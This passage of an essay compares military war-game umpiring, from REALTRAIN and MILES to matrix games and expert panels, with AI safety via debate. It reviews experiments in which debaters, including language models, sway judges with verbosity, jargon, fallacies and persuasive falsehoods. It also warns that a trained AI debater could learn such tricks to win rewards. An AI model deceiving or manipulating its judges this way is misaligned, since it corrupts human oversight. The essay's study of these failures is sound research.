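After each exercise, both sides met for what the institute called an after-action review. During the fighting, a radio station had recorded every casualty, with the time and the weapon. The trainer leading the review went through this record in order and asked the people involved what had happened. A soldier recorded as killed while crossing a field could hear from the man who shot him what had given him away.

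Shriver and colleagues contrast this with the usual critique, in which senior officers gave their opinions of how a unit had performed. The trainer now spoke mainly to bring out lessons. Gray compares this to the method of S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian who reconstructed battles by interviewing groups of soldiers soon after they had fought. Each man knew what he had done, but few knew why it had worked or failed.

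In Verdy's game, the same officer decided who had won a fight and later explained why. In REALTRAIN, telescope sightings determined most of the casualties before the trainer said anything. He could still explain them badly, but that didn't change who had won, and the opposing side was present and could correct him.

Trainers kept considerable influence. They chose the ground and starting positions so that certain problems would probably arise. They also set two or three objectives for each exercise and decided which events deserved discussion. If the sniper kept killing men after his first shot, for example, the trainer might conclude that the squad needed practice taking cover and firing back. This was also expert judgment, but the squad could compare it with what had just happened to them.

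### A trial with 18 squads

The army adopted the system before anyone had tested it properly. Its training command introduced SCOPES in January 1974, six months after the first demonstration to senior infantry trainers. By February 1975, 494 companies had used it at least once. Shriver and colleagues admit that the institute skipped the usual comparison with the old method. A trial would have been expensive, and soldiers and commanders already liked the new one.

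The early figures were encouraging but weak evidence. Three tank platoons lost 73 per cent of their tanks the first time they practised an ambush, 50 per cent the second time and 36 per cent the third. However, the platoons were repeating the same exercise, and their opponents were also gaining experience.

In May 1977, Banks, Hardy and colleagues tested 18 nine-man squads at Fort Ord, California, in three batches of six (*REALTRAIN Validation for Rifle Squads*, 1977). After a first test, they ranked the squads in each batch and divided them so that the two groups started out about equal. Nine squads then had three days of REALTRAIN, and the other nine had three days of conventional training on the same tasks.

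Each squad took the test before and after training, on different ground each time. In the first part, it attacked an observation post where a machine-gun team and two riflemen were well dug in. In the second, it defended a hastily prepared position against ten attackers. Two squads were missing key men on the second test day, which left eight squads in each group to compare.

| Average casualties per test | REALTRAIN, before | REALTRAIN, after | Conventional, before | Conventional, after |
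|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squad's own, attacking | 7.9 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Enemy's, squad attacking | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Squad's own, defending | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Enemy's, squad defending | 4.4 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The researchers used an analysis of variance to test whether chance could explain the REALTRAIN squads' greater improvement. All four differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. The clearest was in enemy casualties during the defence (F = 10.70, p < 0.01). REALTRAIN squads also held their position significantly more often after training, and made more successful attacks on the post. The conventional squads showed no significant improvement in either task.

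The two groups then fought each other, with nine men attacking four riflemen in prepared positions. REALTRAIN squads won 12 of their 18 attacks (67 per cent) and 14 of their 17 defences (82 per cent), while conventional squads won 3 of 17 attacks and 6 of 18 defences. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level (chi-squared test). REALTRAIN squads lost an average of 4.6 men when attacking, against 6.9 for conventional squads (F = 6.95, p < 0.025), and 1.7 when defending, against 2.8 (F = 4.14, p < 0.05).

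These gaps are large, but the trial had weaknesses. The significance tests on casualties in the final fights treated 35 fights as independent, although only 18 squads took part and each fought about four times. This makes the results look more certain than they were, and the difference in defensive casualties only just reached significance. More seriously, one captain trained all the REALTRAIN squads and another trained all the conventional ones. If the first captain was the better teacher, the results would look much the same.

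The researchers also used REALTRAIN's methods to count casualties in every test, which might have favoured squads that had just practised with them for three days. Banks and colleagues answer this fairly well. Of the soldiers in the conventional squads, 85 per cent had taken part in SCOPES exercises before, and every squad practised with the telescopes before the first test. Much of the improvement in enemy casualties also came from grenades, which don't require reading numbers through a telescope.

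### Better rulings or better practice?

REALTRAIN gave soldiers more objective casualty rulings, a live enemy free to choose his own actions, and a review in which that enemy explained what he had seen. The trial compared these changes together against conventional training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rulings.

The conventional squads did about as many field exercises as the others, so extra practice is unlikely to explain the difference. To separate the remaining causes, the institute would have needed more groups. One could have fought a free enemy and held reviews while a trainer decided the casualties by opinion. Another could have used the telescopes without reviews.

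The rulings probably mattered mostly because the rest of the training depended on them. A soldier has little reason to crawl if standing up has no consequences. In the trial, the REALTRAIN squads took an average of 17 minutes to attack the post before training and 53 minutes afterwards, while the conventional squads went from 16 minutes to 23. Shriver and colleagues describe a similar change among leaders, who were used to standing up, shouting and waving their arms. Under REALTRAIN, leaders who did this were soon counted as killed, and their units became disorganized. The leaders learned to delegate and to agree on other signals.

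None of this shows that using the telescopes led to more accurate rulings than a good umpire would have made. To show that, the researchers would have needed to apply both methods to the same fights and compare the results with independent evidence of who would have been hit.

### Lasers and the National Training Center

REALTRAIN needed many controllers, and units complained that this made exercises above platoon level difficult to run. They also complained that the telescopes were useless in the dark. *Development of an Evaluation Model and Training Program* (1976) describes the planned successor, the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES, which was meant for companies and battalions.

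Each weapon carried a harmless laser, and each soldier and vehicle wore detectors. The laser sent a code for the type of weapon, so a rifle could kill a rifleman but not a tank. A wider beam registered near misses. A soldier who heard a few short beeps knew someone was shooting at him. A continuous buzz meant he was dead, so neither he nor a controller had to decide whether he had been hit.

At the National Training Center in the California desert, the army added a system that recorded where units were, who was firing and who was still alive. Analysts could replay the battle from above during the review. A related system compared soldiers' positions with the area that artillery, mines or chemicals would have affected, and calculated the casualties.

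| Decision | 1941 | REALTRAIN | MILES and the training centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a rifle shot hit? | Umpire estimated losses for the whole unit | Soldier read a helmet number | Laser and detector |
| Did a tank gun hit? | Umpire compared the number of guns on each side | Controller looked along the gun | Laser and detector |
| Whom did artillery kill? | Umpire applied a rate to units near a flag | Controller judged who was close enough | Computed from positions, with controllers filling gaps |
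| Could a unit advance? | Umpires decided | Its own leader decided | Its own leader decided |
| Why did it win or lose? | Umpires' critique | Both sides, led by a trainer | Both sides, led by a trainer with recordings |

Controllers still had a lot to do. In the late 1990s, Begley, Anderson and colleagues examined 155 new and planned weapon and reconnaissance systems for *Assessing the Benefits of Implementing Tactical Engagement Simulation Concepts*. They found 228 separate tasks that trainers would have to perform in exercises with these systems. About 40 per cent were in the category that included minefields.

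Trainers still had much of this work to do when a mortar crew fired a guided shell. One trainer watched the soldier who called for fire and pointed a laser at the target. Another checked the work of the fire direction centre, and a third watched the mortar crew. If all three were satisfied, the analysts called the trainer nearest the target, who declared the vehicle destroyed. People still decided the result, but mostly by checking procedures instead of estimating damage. Begley and colleagues calculated that the five most useful improvements they considered would remove 59 per cent of the trainers' tasks.

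### What the sensors missed, and how to fool them

MILES recorded hits much better than misses. Begley and colleagues note that trainers often couldn't tell where a round had landed if it hadn't hit a target. This made it hard to judge whether a platoon had spread its fire well or had aimed it all at the same tank.

Foot soldiers were also largely missing from the records. The device that reported soldiers' positions and casualties weighed 16 pounds, and some training centres didn't make everyone wear it. Soldiers without it could still "kill" and be "killed" by laser, but the central system recorded none of this. Trainers had to radio in what the infantry were doing and use a laser pistol to "kill" anyone caught by artillery. An analyst who relied only on the recordings could easily have concluded that the vehicles had done most of the fighting.

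The designers of MILES expected some soldiers to cheat, so they let a soldier who was hit stop the buzzing only by disabling his own laser, which also stopped him from shooting. A soldier could still defeat the telescopes by smearing mud over his helmet number, or the lasers by hanging a jacket over his detectors. He could also hide from the lasers behind a bush, because leaves can block a laser beam but won't stop a bullet.

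I found little written evidence of how often soldiers did any of this. The institute's reports deal mainly with whether the equipment worked and whether soldiers learned from it. Cheating may still have been a smaller problem than the laser's errors, since an opponent who had shot the same man six times could complain at the review. An honest soldier who survived because a bush blocked the laser would not know that the bush offered no real protection, and he might hide behind one in battle.

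### Turning hits into grades

Recorded hits aren't enough to judge whether a unit has done well. Army staff used 21 criteria to rate eight methods of evaluating units with MILES. They chose one that had no precise standards of performance and relied on evaluators to interpret the record of events and casualties in light of the situation. According to *An Application of Tactical Engagement Simulation for Unit Proficiency Measurement* (1979), the army's existing measurements of unit performance still depended largely on judgment.

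Root and Word, in *Development of a Test Bed for Evaluation of Small Unit Doctrinal Alternatives*, had tried to go further with a formula that subtracts a unit's costs from its achievements:

P = (A − A<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>min</sub>) − C / C<sub>max</sub>

A is the unit's achievement and C is its cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The commander sets A<sub>min</sub>, the lowest achievement he will accept, and C<sub>max</sub>, the highest cost. The unit passes if P is at least zero, A is at least A<sub>min</sub>, and C is at most C<sub>max</sub>.

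Experienced officers ranked imaginary outcomes from best to worst, and researchers used the rankings to work out how much each part of the result should count. In Root and Word's illustration, taking the objective counts for 50 per cent of the achievement score and casualties among the defenders for 30 per cent.

Suppose a platoon takes a hill and kills half the defenders, but scores nothing on the remaining items. Its achievement is 0.50 for the hill plus 0.15 for the casualties, or 0.65. If the limits are 0.17 and 0.70, as in Root and Word's example, and the platoon's cost is 0.42, P is about −0.02 and the platoon fails. If the officers had weighted the hill at 60 per cent and casualties at 20 per cent, the achievement would be 0.70. With the same limits, P for the same battle would be about 0.04 and the platoon would pass.

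Root and Word also needed to check that the formula gave sensible grades. They planned to compare its results with experts' opinions of how well the units had performed, and acknowledged the irony.

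## Matrix games and expert panels: rulings on players' arguments

Many modern war games depend on questions such as whether a neutral government would lend its airfield to one side in a war. Lasers that show who shot whom can't answer such questions, and armies have no firing trials or casualty tables for them. Matrix games are the closest military practice to AI debate because the players argue these questions in front of the umpire, who rules on their arguments.

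Turnitsa credits the matrix game to Chris Engle and mentions that the US Army War College has used it. On each turn, a player states an action and argues that it should succeed, and the opponents give reasons why it should fail. The umpire then sets a probability of success, and a dice roll decides the result.

### One turn with numbers

In an invented example, Blue wants Norland, a neutral country, to open an airfield to Blue's aircraft. Blue argues that Norland's air force already trains with Blue's, that Red frightened Norland last month by testing a missile near its coast, and that Blue will pay for a longer runway. Red replies that Norland votes in six weeks and that the governing party's main ally opposes foreign bases. Red also buys a third of Norland's exports.

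The umpire starts at 50 per cent, adds 10 points for each of Blue's three reasons, and subtracts 10 for the election and 10 for the exports. Blue therefore needs 60 or less on percentage dice, which give a number from 1 to 100. Blue rolls 71, so Norland refuses.

An umpire can name a figure without adding up points, but adding them up shows how an argument changes the odds. If Red persuades the umpire that the exports deserve 30 points instead of 10, Blue's chance falls to 40 per cent.

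The umpire must also decide what form the refusal takes. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides from a British military war-gaming school, Mouat separates a common failure from a defeat and a disaster. Norland might put off its answer until after the election, or send Blue's training teams home. Unless the umpire has said beforehand which throws produce which outcome, they choose part of the result after seeing the dice.

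Mouat also asks people who call a result "definite" or "impossible" to give a percentage. He points out that no adjective means a 30 per cent chance to most people. Two experts who both call Norland's agreement "unlikely" may have 10 and 40 per cent in mind, and they won't notice the difference until they give figures.

### Totten's ratio

Umpires set odds by judgment long before the matrix game. Charles Totten described the method in *Strategos*, an 1880 war game for the US Army. Rick Danger reprints the main passages in *Notas do primeiro DM* (2014).

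Totten told the referee, his word for the umpire, to remember that "anything can be attempted". The results would show whether an attempt was wise. One of his tables helped with common cases, but he admitted that it did not cover everything, and where it lacked data "the Referee must originate". Even then, the referee should seldom settle the question outright. He should turn it into "a ratio, in which both sides receive due consideration", and let the dice, which the players threw openly, decide "without prejudice to either side".

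Totten's referee had as much discretion as Verdy's umpire, since he could set any odds he thought right, but like Meckel's umpire, he had to use it before anyone knew the result.

The idea later spread beyond the army. According to Playing at the World's *Strategos in the Twin Cities* (2013), war gamers in Minnesota adapted Totten's rules in the late 1960s, and the role of his referee carried over from their games into Dungeons & Dragons. Players there can also propose anything, and the referee decides whether it could work, sometimes using dice.

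### What the dice can't correct

Totten's method separates estimating a probability from choosing a winner. Suppose Blue and Red fight ten battles, each with an even chance. An umpire who favours Blue and picks the winners can give Blue all ten and defend every ruling, because each battle could have gone either way. If the umpire must state odds instead, they might put Blue's chance at 65 per cent each time, which is also easy to defend. When chance decides each battle at those odds, Blue wins six or seven on average and has only about a 1 per cent chance of winning all ten.

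The remaining bias does more damage when a plan needs several successes in a row. If Blue must succeed at four steps, each with an even chance, the whole plan works about 6 times in 100. If the umpire puts each step at 65 per cent, it works about 18 times in 100. Players who checked each figure separately would probably not object, yet the plan would seem almost three times as likely to work as it was.

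Players can also raise their odds even when the umpire is impartial. If every plausible reason adds 10 points, players benefit from offering more reasons, including weak ones. The umpire can ignore reasons that the opponents refute, but this works only if the opponents spot the weak ones and have time to answer them.

The results also do not reveal a bad estimate, because when an umpire says 65 per cent, the dice make the action succeed about 65 times in 100 whether or not the figure was sensible. Debate researchers usually have an answer key, so they can take all the answers that a judge rated 65 per cent likely to be right and count how many were.

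A debate judge who states odds doesn't need dice. Developers can reward each debater in proportion to the probability the judge gives its side, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge's votes. This removes the luck of the dice, but a debater still gets a higher reward if a persuasive falsehood raises the judge's estimate.

### Experts with two hours to rule

Large professional games usually leave such questions to a panel of specialists. In February 2022, the US Naval War College held an online forum on how these panels work, which about 40 people attended. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the talks.

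Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college, explained that the players and the panel usually don't meet. The players send in orders, and the panel's specialists argue among themselves about what would happen before reporting back. The process therefore mostly leaves out the players' arguments, which are central to a matrix game.

The panel would have little time to hear players' arguments. With two moves a day, it has about two hours to adjudicate each one. In one game, Global 14B, the players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the panel turned them into 214 pieces of feedback. Sorting the orders can take up to a third of the time, which would leave 80 minutes of a two-hour session, or about seven seconds per order if the panel took them one by one. The specialists divide up the work, so each order gets longer than that, but they can hear little argument about most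 of them.

The players, like the panel members, are often subject-matter experts (SMEs). When a report contradicts what they expected, they conclude that the panel doesn't know the subject, and some stop taking the game seriously. Pellegrino calls the resulting arguments "SME-on-SME violence". Sometimes the players are wrong because the panel can see things they can't, such as the submarine that sank their ship. But Pellegrino doubts that either group has much experience of the kind of war they are simulating. "I'm not sure anyone can really tell me how to repel 20 bombers" from a ship, he said.

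He also observed that experts still follow rules, which they have built from their own careers. Major Raymond said much the same of game directors in 1881. A panel of five specialists may therefore bring five different sets of unwritten rules, which it has two hours to reconcile.

### Does discussion improve the ruling?

At the forum, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that runs 10 to 20 war games a year, defended having experts debate outcomes. He argued that war games exist to give people a shared story about what might happen. In his view, the largest error in that story comes from the players, who can't predict what they would do in a real crisis, so a more precise combat model adds little. He thought experts who debate an outcome will pool what they know, compromise, and reach something plausible, and that this is far more robust than relying on dice alone.

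If a game's purpose is to get officers thinking about an unfamiliar problem, a plausible ruling may be good enough. This part of the defence doesn't apply to AI debate, where developers want the verdict itself and train on it, so a plausible but wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater.

Sepinsky's trust in compromise is more doubtful. Suppose three experts privately put an action's chance of success at 20, 30 and 70 per cent. The most senior, who thinks 70, speaks first, and the panel settles on 60. The panel then reports that all three agree, although two of them thought the action would probably fail.

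Evidence of this kind of pressure comes from players. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, told the forum about his study of the records of American political and military games from the Cold War. When some players suggested using nuclear weapons, the others laughed at them or ignored them. One audience member thought that players hadn't wanted their peers to see them as warmongers. The players were senior officials in a private room, much like members of expert panels, so panelists probably feel the same pressure.

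Rank can also settle a question openly. Mouat's list of ways to adjudicate includes "Senior Officer Present" alongside the panel of military judges. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) names three groups of senior people who can damage a game: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game.

Panels could easily reduce the pressure by having each expert write down a probability before anyone speaks. The director would then know how closely the experts agreed before the discussion, and could keep a record of their estimates. If the estimates were 20, 30 and 70 percent, the report could give that range instead of a single figure of 60 percent. As with juries, separate estimates don't correct a bias that the experts share.

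The Navy Warfare Development Command gives its umpires more time. Will Startin, who designs its games, said the players have two weeks to plan a move and the umpires have two weeks to rule on it. A lead umpire checks that the panel has reached each ruling fairly and can explain the assumptions and documents behind it. Umpires have time to look things up and change their minds, but a game may have only two moves.

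### The umpire as the strongest player

In his talk *Adjudication*, Naval War College professor Downes-Martin (2011) goes further, arguing that umpires in many modern games are not impartial controllers. In a tank battle, physics and the record of past fights limit what can happen, so the umpire only has to pick among known possibilities. But nobody has fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so umpires of such a game must first decide what is possible, then what happened, and then what each side finds out. They know no more about such a war than the players do, yet everything the players respond to comes from them. In a later article, also titled *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) applies this criticism only to games that explore unfamiliar problems, not to those that teach officers about well-understood ones.

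Pauly's research includes a game that fits the charge, one of the few in which a team used nuclear weapons. The Red team, playing the Soviet Union, had written an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the control group carried it out without asking whether Red now wanted to give it. As someone at the forum remarked, drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The umpires partly made the decision to strike, so this game is not a clear case of players choosing nuclear war.

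Downes-Martin also draws on psychology to argue that umpires will be overconfident. He cites research in which people in the bottom quarter for skill rated themselves well above average, and says that everyone is unskilled at a problem nobody has faced. This goes further than the finding, because being new to a problem isn't the same as being among the worst at it. His argument is stronger for experienced people, who can mistake past success for control over a new situation. But this research wasn't about umpires, so it only gives a reason to check them.

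Downes-Martin proposes that analysts treat umpires as players and study their decisions too. He also wants games to focus on why people acted and what they believed, since beliefs change slowly and may carry over into a real crisis. The college partly tried this in 2009, in a nuclear game with US Strategic Command. Analysts compared the message each side meant to send with the one the other side received. They did not collect the same information from the umpires, though Downes-Martin thinks they easily could have.

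He hypothesises that recording beliefs is valuable, but notes in a diagram accompanying the talk that people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable. An umpire who favoured Blue might sincerely give other reasons for a ruling. Comparing the umpire's rulings for each side would be a better test than asking the umpire.

### Would two panels agree?

The college's own guide, *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues), lists the lack of criteria for telling whether a game is flawed among the obstacles to scholarship in the field. Agreement between panels would be one such criterion, and it is simple to measure. A director could give the same orders and background to two panels that can't talk to each other, and compare the odds they set. If one panel gave Blue's request to Norland a 30 per cent chance and the other gave it 70, anyone using the game's results would want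 to know. The test requires a second set of experts, who are already scarce and busy.

A language model could make the comparison much easier, because it can rule on the same arguments a hundred times. Computers already do some of the umpires' work. Charles Starkey, another speaker at the 2022 forum, described a combat model that can simulate 30 days of fighting between brigades in seconds. But Startin's team had found no satisfactory tool for working out what players intended by their orders. Language models can now read such orders, and could also weigh players' arguments.

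But a model could give an argument the same odds every time and still be biased, like Judge A. A director could check for bias by having someone rewrite the same reasons at different lengths, or switch which side gives them, and seeing whether the odds change.

### Gaming the game in the classroom

Today's military classrooms provide better evidence of rule gaming than the Prussian records do. For *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, Kuehn (2021) interviewed experienced teachers at an American military school for officers with about 15 to 17 years' service. They said some students "game the game", looking for ways to score points under the rules instead of thinking about why a decision makes sense. Kuehn accepts that finding a loophole takes critical thinking, but says it disrupts the learning and makes that learning harder for teachers to observe.

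Other students "fight the game". When their side loses more troops than they expected, they blame a flaw in the game and learn nothing from the loss. Mouat warns of the same habit and of its opposite, in which winners decide that the game must be good.

Fighting the game is sometimes justified, because games do have flaws. Meckel was doing it when he complained about the three platoons, and he was right. A teacher can tell whether a complaint is justified only by asking what the student thinks went wrong and checking whether correcting it would have changed the result.

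The teachers' main remedy is to make winning matter less. In the discussion afterwards, they focus on the decisions that shaped the game, why those decisions turned out as they did, and what the students might do next time. During play, they can stop to ask a team for its reasoning. Kuehn suggests changing the order sheets so that teams also record their reasons and the risks they see. Students also get to learn complicated rules before being graded, and some games can be ungraded.

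Teachers grade broad skills, such as framing a problem and managing risk, because a competitive game can develop in too many ways for there to be a single correct answer. Two departments used written rubrics, but the teachers weren't fully satisfied with them, partly because colleagues found them hard to apply.

Kuehn's study covers one school and a few teachers, and it doesn't measure how often students exploited the rules or whether the remedies stopped them. The remedies are sensible for people, who can come to care about more than the score. Developers who train an AI debater on verdicts can't make winning matter less in the same way, because they reward winning. Asking for reasons may also help less, since a debater can learn which reasons the judge favors.

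Even with human students, the remedies depend on the teacher noticing what is going on. In long games the teachers moved between the teams' rooms and the room where they worked out the results, so they missed much of the discussion. About a third were in their first year of teaching and still learning the rules.

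## AI debates judged by people

Researchers who study AI debate usually have an answer key, which the umpire in a matrix game does not. They can count how often people pick the right side and see how that changes when one debater uses jargon or when several judges vote.

### A text the judge can't see

The early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues tried one- and two-turn debates in 2022, and Carro and colleagues report that these did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments in which the debaters could see the source text but the judge could not, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from judges, and used language models as debaters.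 Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

The hidden text matters because it gives the debaters evidence to show the judge. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge doesn't know what to ask for. In a debate, an opponent can quote that passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* traces many of the judges' errors in consultancy to this kind of one-sided fact-finding.

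Khan and colleagues labelled the causes of wrong verdicts, sometimes more than one per verdict. In 14 wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence. Judges misread the exchange or missed key evidence in 25 wrong debate verdicts, compared with 11 in consultancy, and had trouble following the exchange in 9, compared with 1. But most wrong debate verdicts came from poor work by the honest debater, who usually picked the wrong quotations.

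The results favour debate over consultancy, but the gap in accuracy is a poor measure of how much more debate would reward honesty in training. Suppose one judge believes truthful consultants 80 per cent of the time and lying ones 60 per cent of the time, while another believes them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If half the consultants lie, both judges are right in 60 per cent of cases. But a consultant gains more by telling the truth under the second judge, who believes truthful consultants one and a half times as often as liars, compared with one and a third times for the first. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore compare the logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by about 0.29 for the first judge and 0.41 for the second. They argue that this difference matches accuracy in debates where both sides speak at once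 but not in consultancy, so earlier experiments compared the wrong figures. Their objection doesn't show that consultancy is better.

### Unfamiliar technologies

A judge who can't see the text has few wrong beliefs about it to correct. People who judge real debates will often already have opinions, some of them wrong. Carro and colleagues tested this situation with 507 people recruited online, using debates that had no hidden text.

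The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half the participants held the correct general belief about their topic and half the wrong one.

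Each person picked one of the two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote at the same time so that neither could answer the other within a round. After the debate, each person chose again.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), which works out to 53 of 92 people instead of 38. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance, but people became more confident.

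This is good evidence that debate changes minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, probably through bad luck. If some of its members were guessing, a second guess would have moved the group's score back towards 50 per cent even without the debate. The final figure is also modest, since 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven.

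Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They got 58.4 per cent right, almost the same share as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction spreads to related beliefs. It may, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

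More confident judges were right more often. Of everyone who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those who put their confidence at 75 or more. A developer could use only the confident verdicts for training, but this would mean discarding most of them. A threshold of 85 left 27.6 per cent of verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75 per cent.

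### The same debates before model judges

Language models judged the debates too. The table shows the results for people and for six of the models when the researchers didn't tell the models what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
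| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The models already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data, so they had less to learn from debate. That explains the small gains but not the losses. Gemma, a small open model, answered most of the questions correctly before it read the debate but did no better than chance afterward.

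The researchers also tried to make the models resemble people with opinions by including a true or false general belief in their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

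Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This fits the hidden-text experiments and would also explain why people, who knew little about these technologies, gained more than the models did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also notes that in many of the successful experiments, the judge lacked decisive evidence.

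### Detective stories with one side dressed up

Unlike the debaters in that experiment, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote tricks into debates to see whether judges would fall for them (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions, such as one in which a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had suspected that person. Each model set the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, for six turns in all. The judge hadn't read the story, and both models had to keep to its facts.

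The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring rearranged what the judge had already heard so that an early impression would dominate.
- Verbosity made the speeches longer and added another supporting reason.
- Fallacies put in faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two possibilities.
- Jargon replaced plain words with technical or legal-sounding ones.

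For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, with two versions of each manipulation on each side, for a total of 68 debates. They recruited 400 people to judge one debate each, then excluded 31 who had read too fast or failed a check on the story, which left 369. Judges earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

To estimate the effect, they fitted the model

logit P = α + βX

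where P is the probability that a judge sides with the first speaker, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. X is 1 if the first speaker's turns are manipulated, −1 if the second speaker's are, and 0 if neither's are. A positive β means that manipulation helps whoever uses it.

On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). If two sides would normally each win half the time, the side using them would win about 59 debates in 100. The gap between using the manipulations and facing them is twice the shift, or about 17 points.

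| Manipulation | Shift, in percentage points | 95% interval | p, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.401 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.401 |

None of the four manipulations is significant alone. The plan called for only about 80 people per manipulation, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size. The estimates are close together, so all four may work about equally well, but one or two may do nothing. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so the verbosity manipulation changed content as well as style.

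Tricks helped honest debaters as well as dishonest ones, so the shift can be toward the truth or away from it. As with Judge A's preference for length, much of the effect might cancel out if both sides learned the same tricks. Fallacies are probably an exception, since they are presumably more useful to a debater with a weak case.

Liu and colleagues report a larger effect for speaking order. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could also arise if the first two stories were easier to judge. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

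Few judges noticed the manipulation. When asked afterwards, 30 per cent correctly named the manipulated side and 11 per cent correctly named the type of manipulation. The 88 people who identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Perhaps noticing the manipulation protected them, but they answered after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side's case may be more willing to call that side biased.

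Some judges also explained their verdicts. Those who wrote about physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who wrote about other things, such as motive or opportunity. The researchers suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but haven't tested whether this helps.

### Chosen to work, and left unanswered

How much these results reveal about real debates depends on two features of the design.

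Before any person saw the debates, six language models judged each manipulated version and the plain version of the same story. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of speeches that had already swayed at least one model, and typical long-winded or jargon-filled speeches would probably have a smaller effect.

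This selection makes the experiment more realistic as a model of AI debate in one respect, because training also produces many arguments and favours those that win. The experiment selected once, using a stand-in for the judge, while training selects over thousands of rounds against the actual judge. A trained debater might find speeches that move people by much more than 8.6 points. It might also settle on tricks that nobody thought to test.

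The other feature, which makes the debates less realistic, is that the researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the opponent's unchanged. Suppose the first speaker's new argument is that either the colonel took the necklace or nobody did. In a real debate, the second speaker would point out that there were other guests. Here the second speaker still replies to the old argument, which did not contain the false choice, so the judge never hears the objection. The extra reason in a long speech also goes unanswered.

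Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond". The opponents in their experiment still had turns, but their rebuttals answered the original speeches instead of the manipulated ones. The experiment therefore shows that people are open to these tricks when nobody answers them, but it does not fairly test the central claim of Irving and colleagues that lies are easier to refute than to tell. A fairer test would have the opponents write new replies to the manipulated speeches, and compare how far people shift with and without those replies.

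Replies might not remove the effect. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined 12 logic debates in which their strongest model judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. People may be better at using such corrections, but the detective-story experiment can't show whether they are.

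### Trusting the machine

In both experiments, the judge could not tell which answer the AI itself favoured. In practice, people who check an AI's work will often have seen its answer already and know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges in that position.

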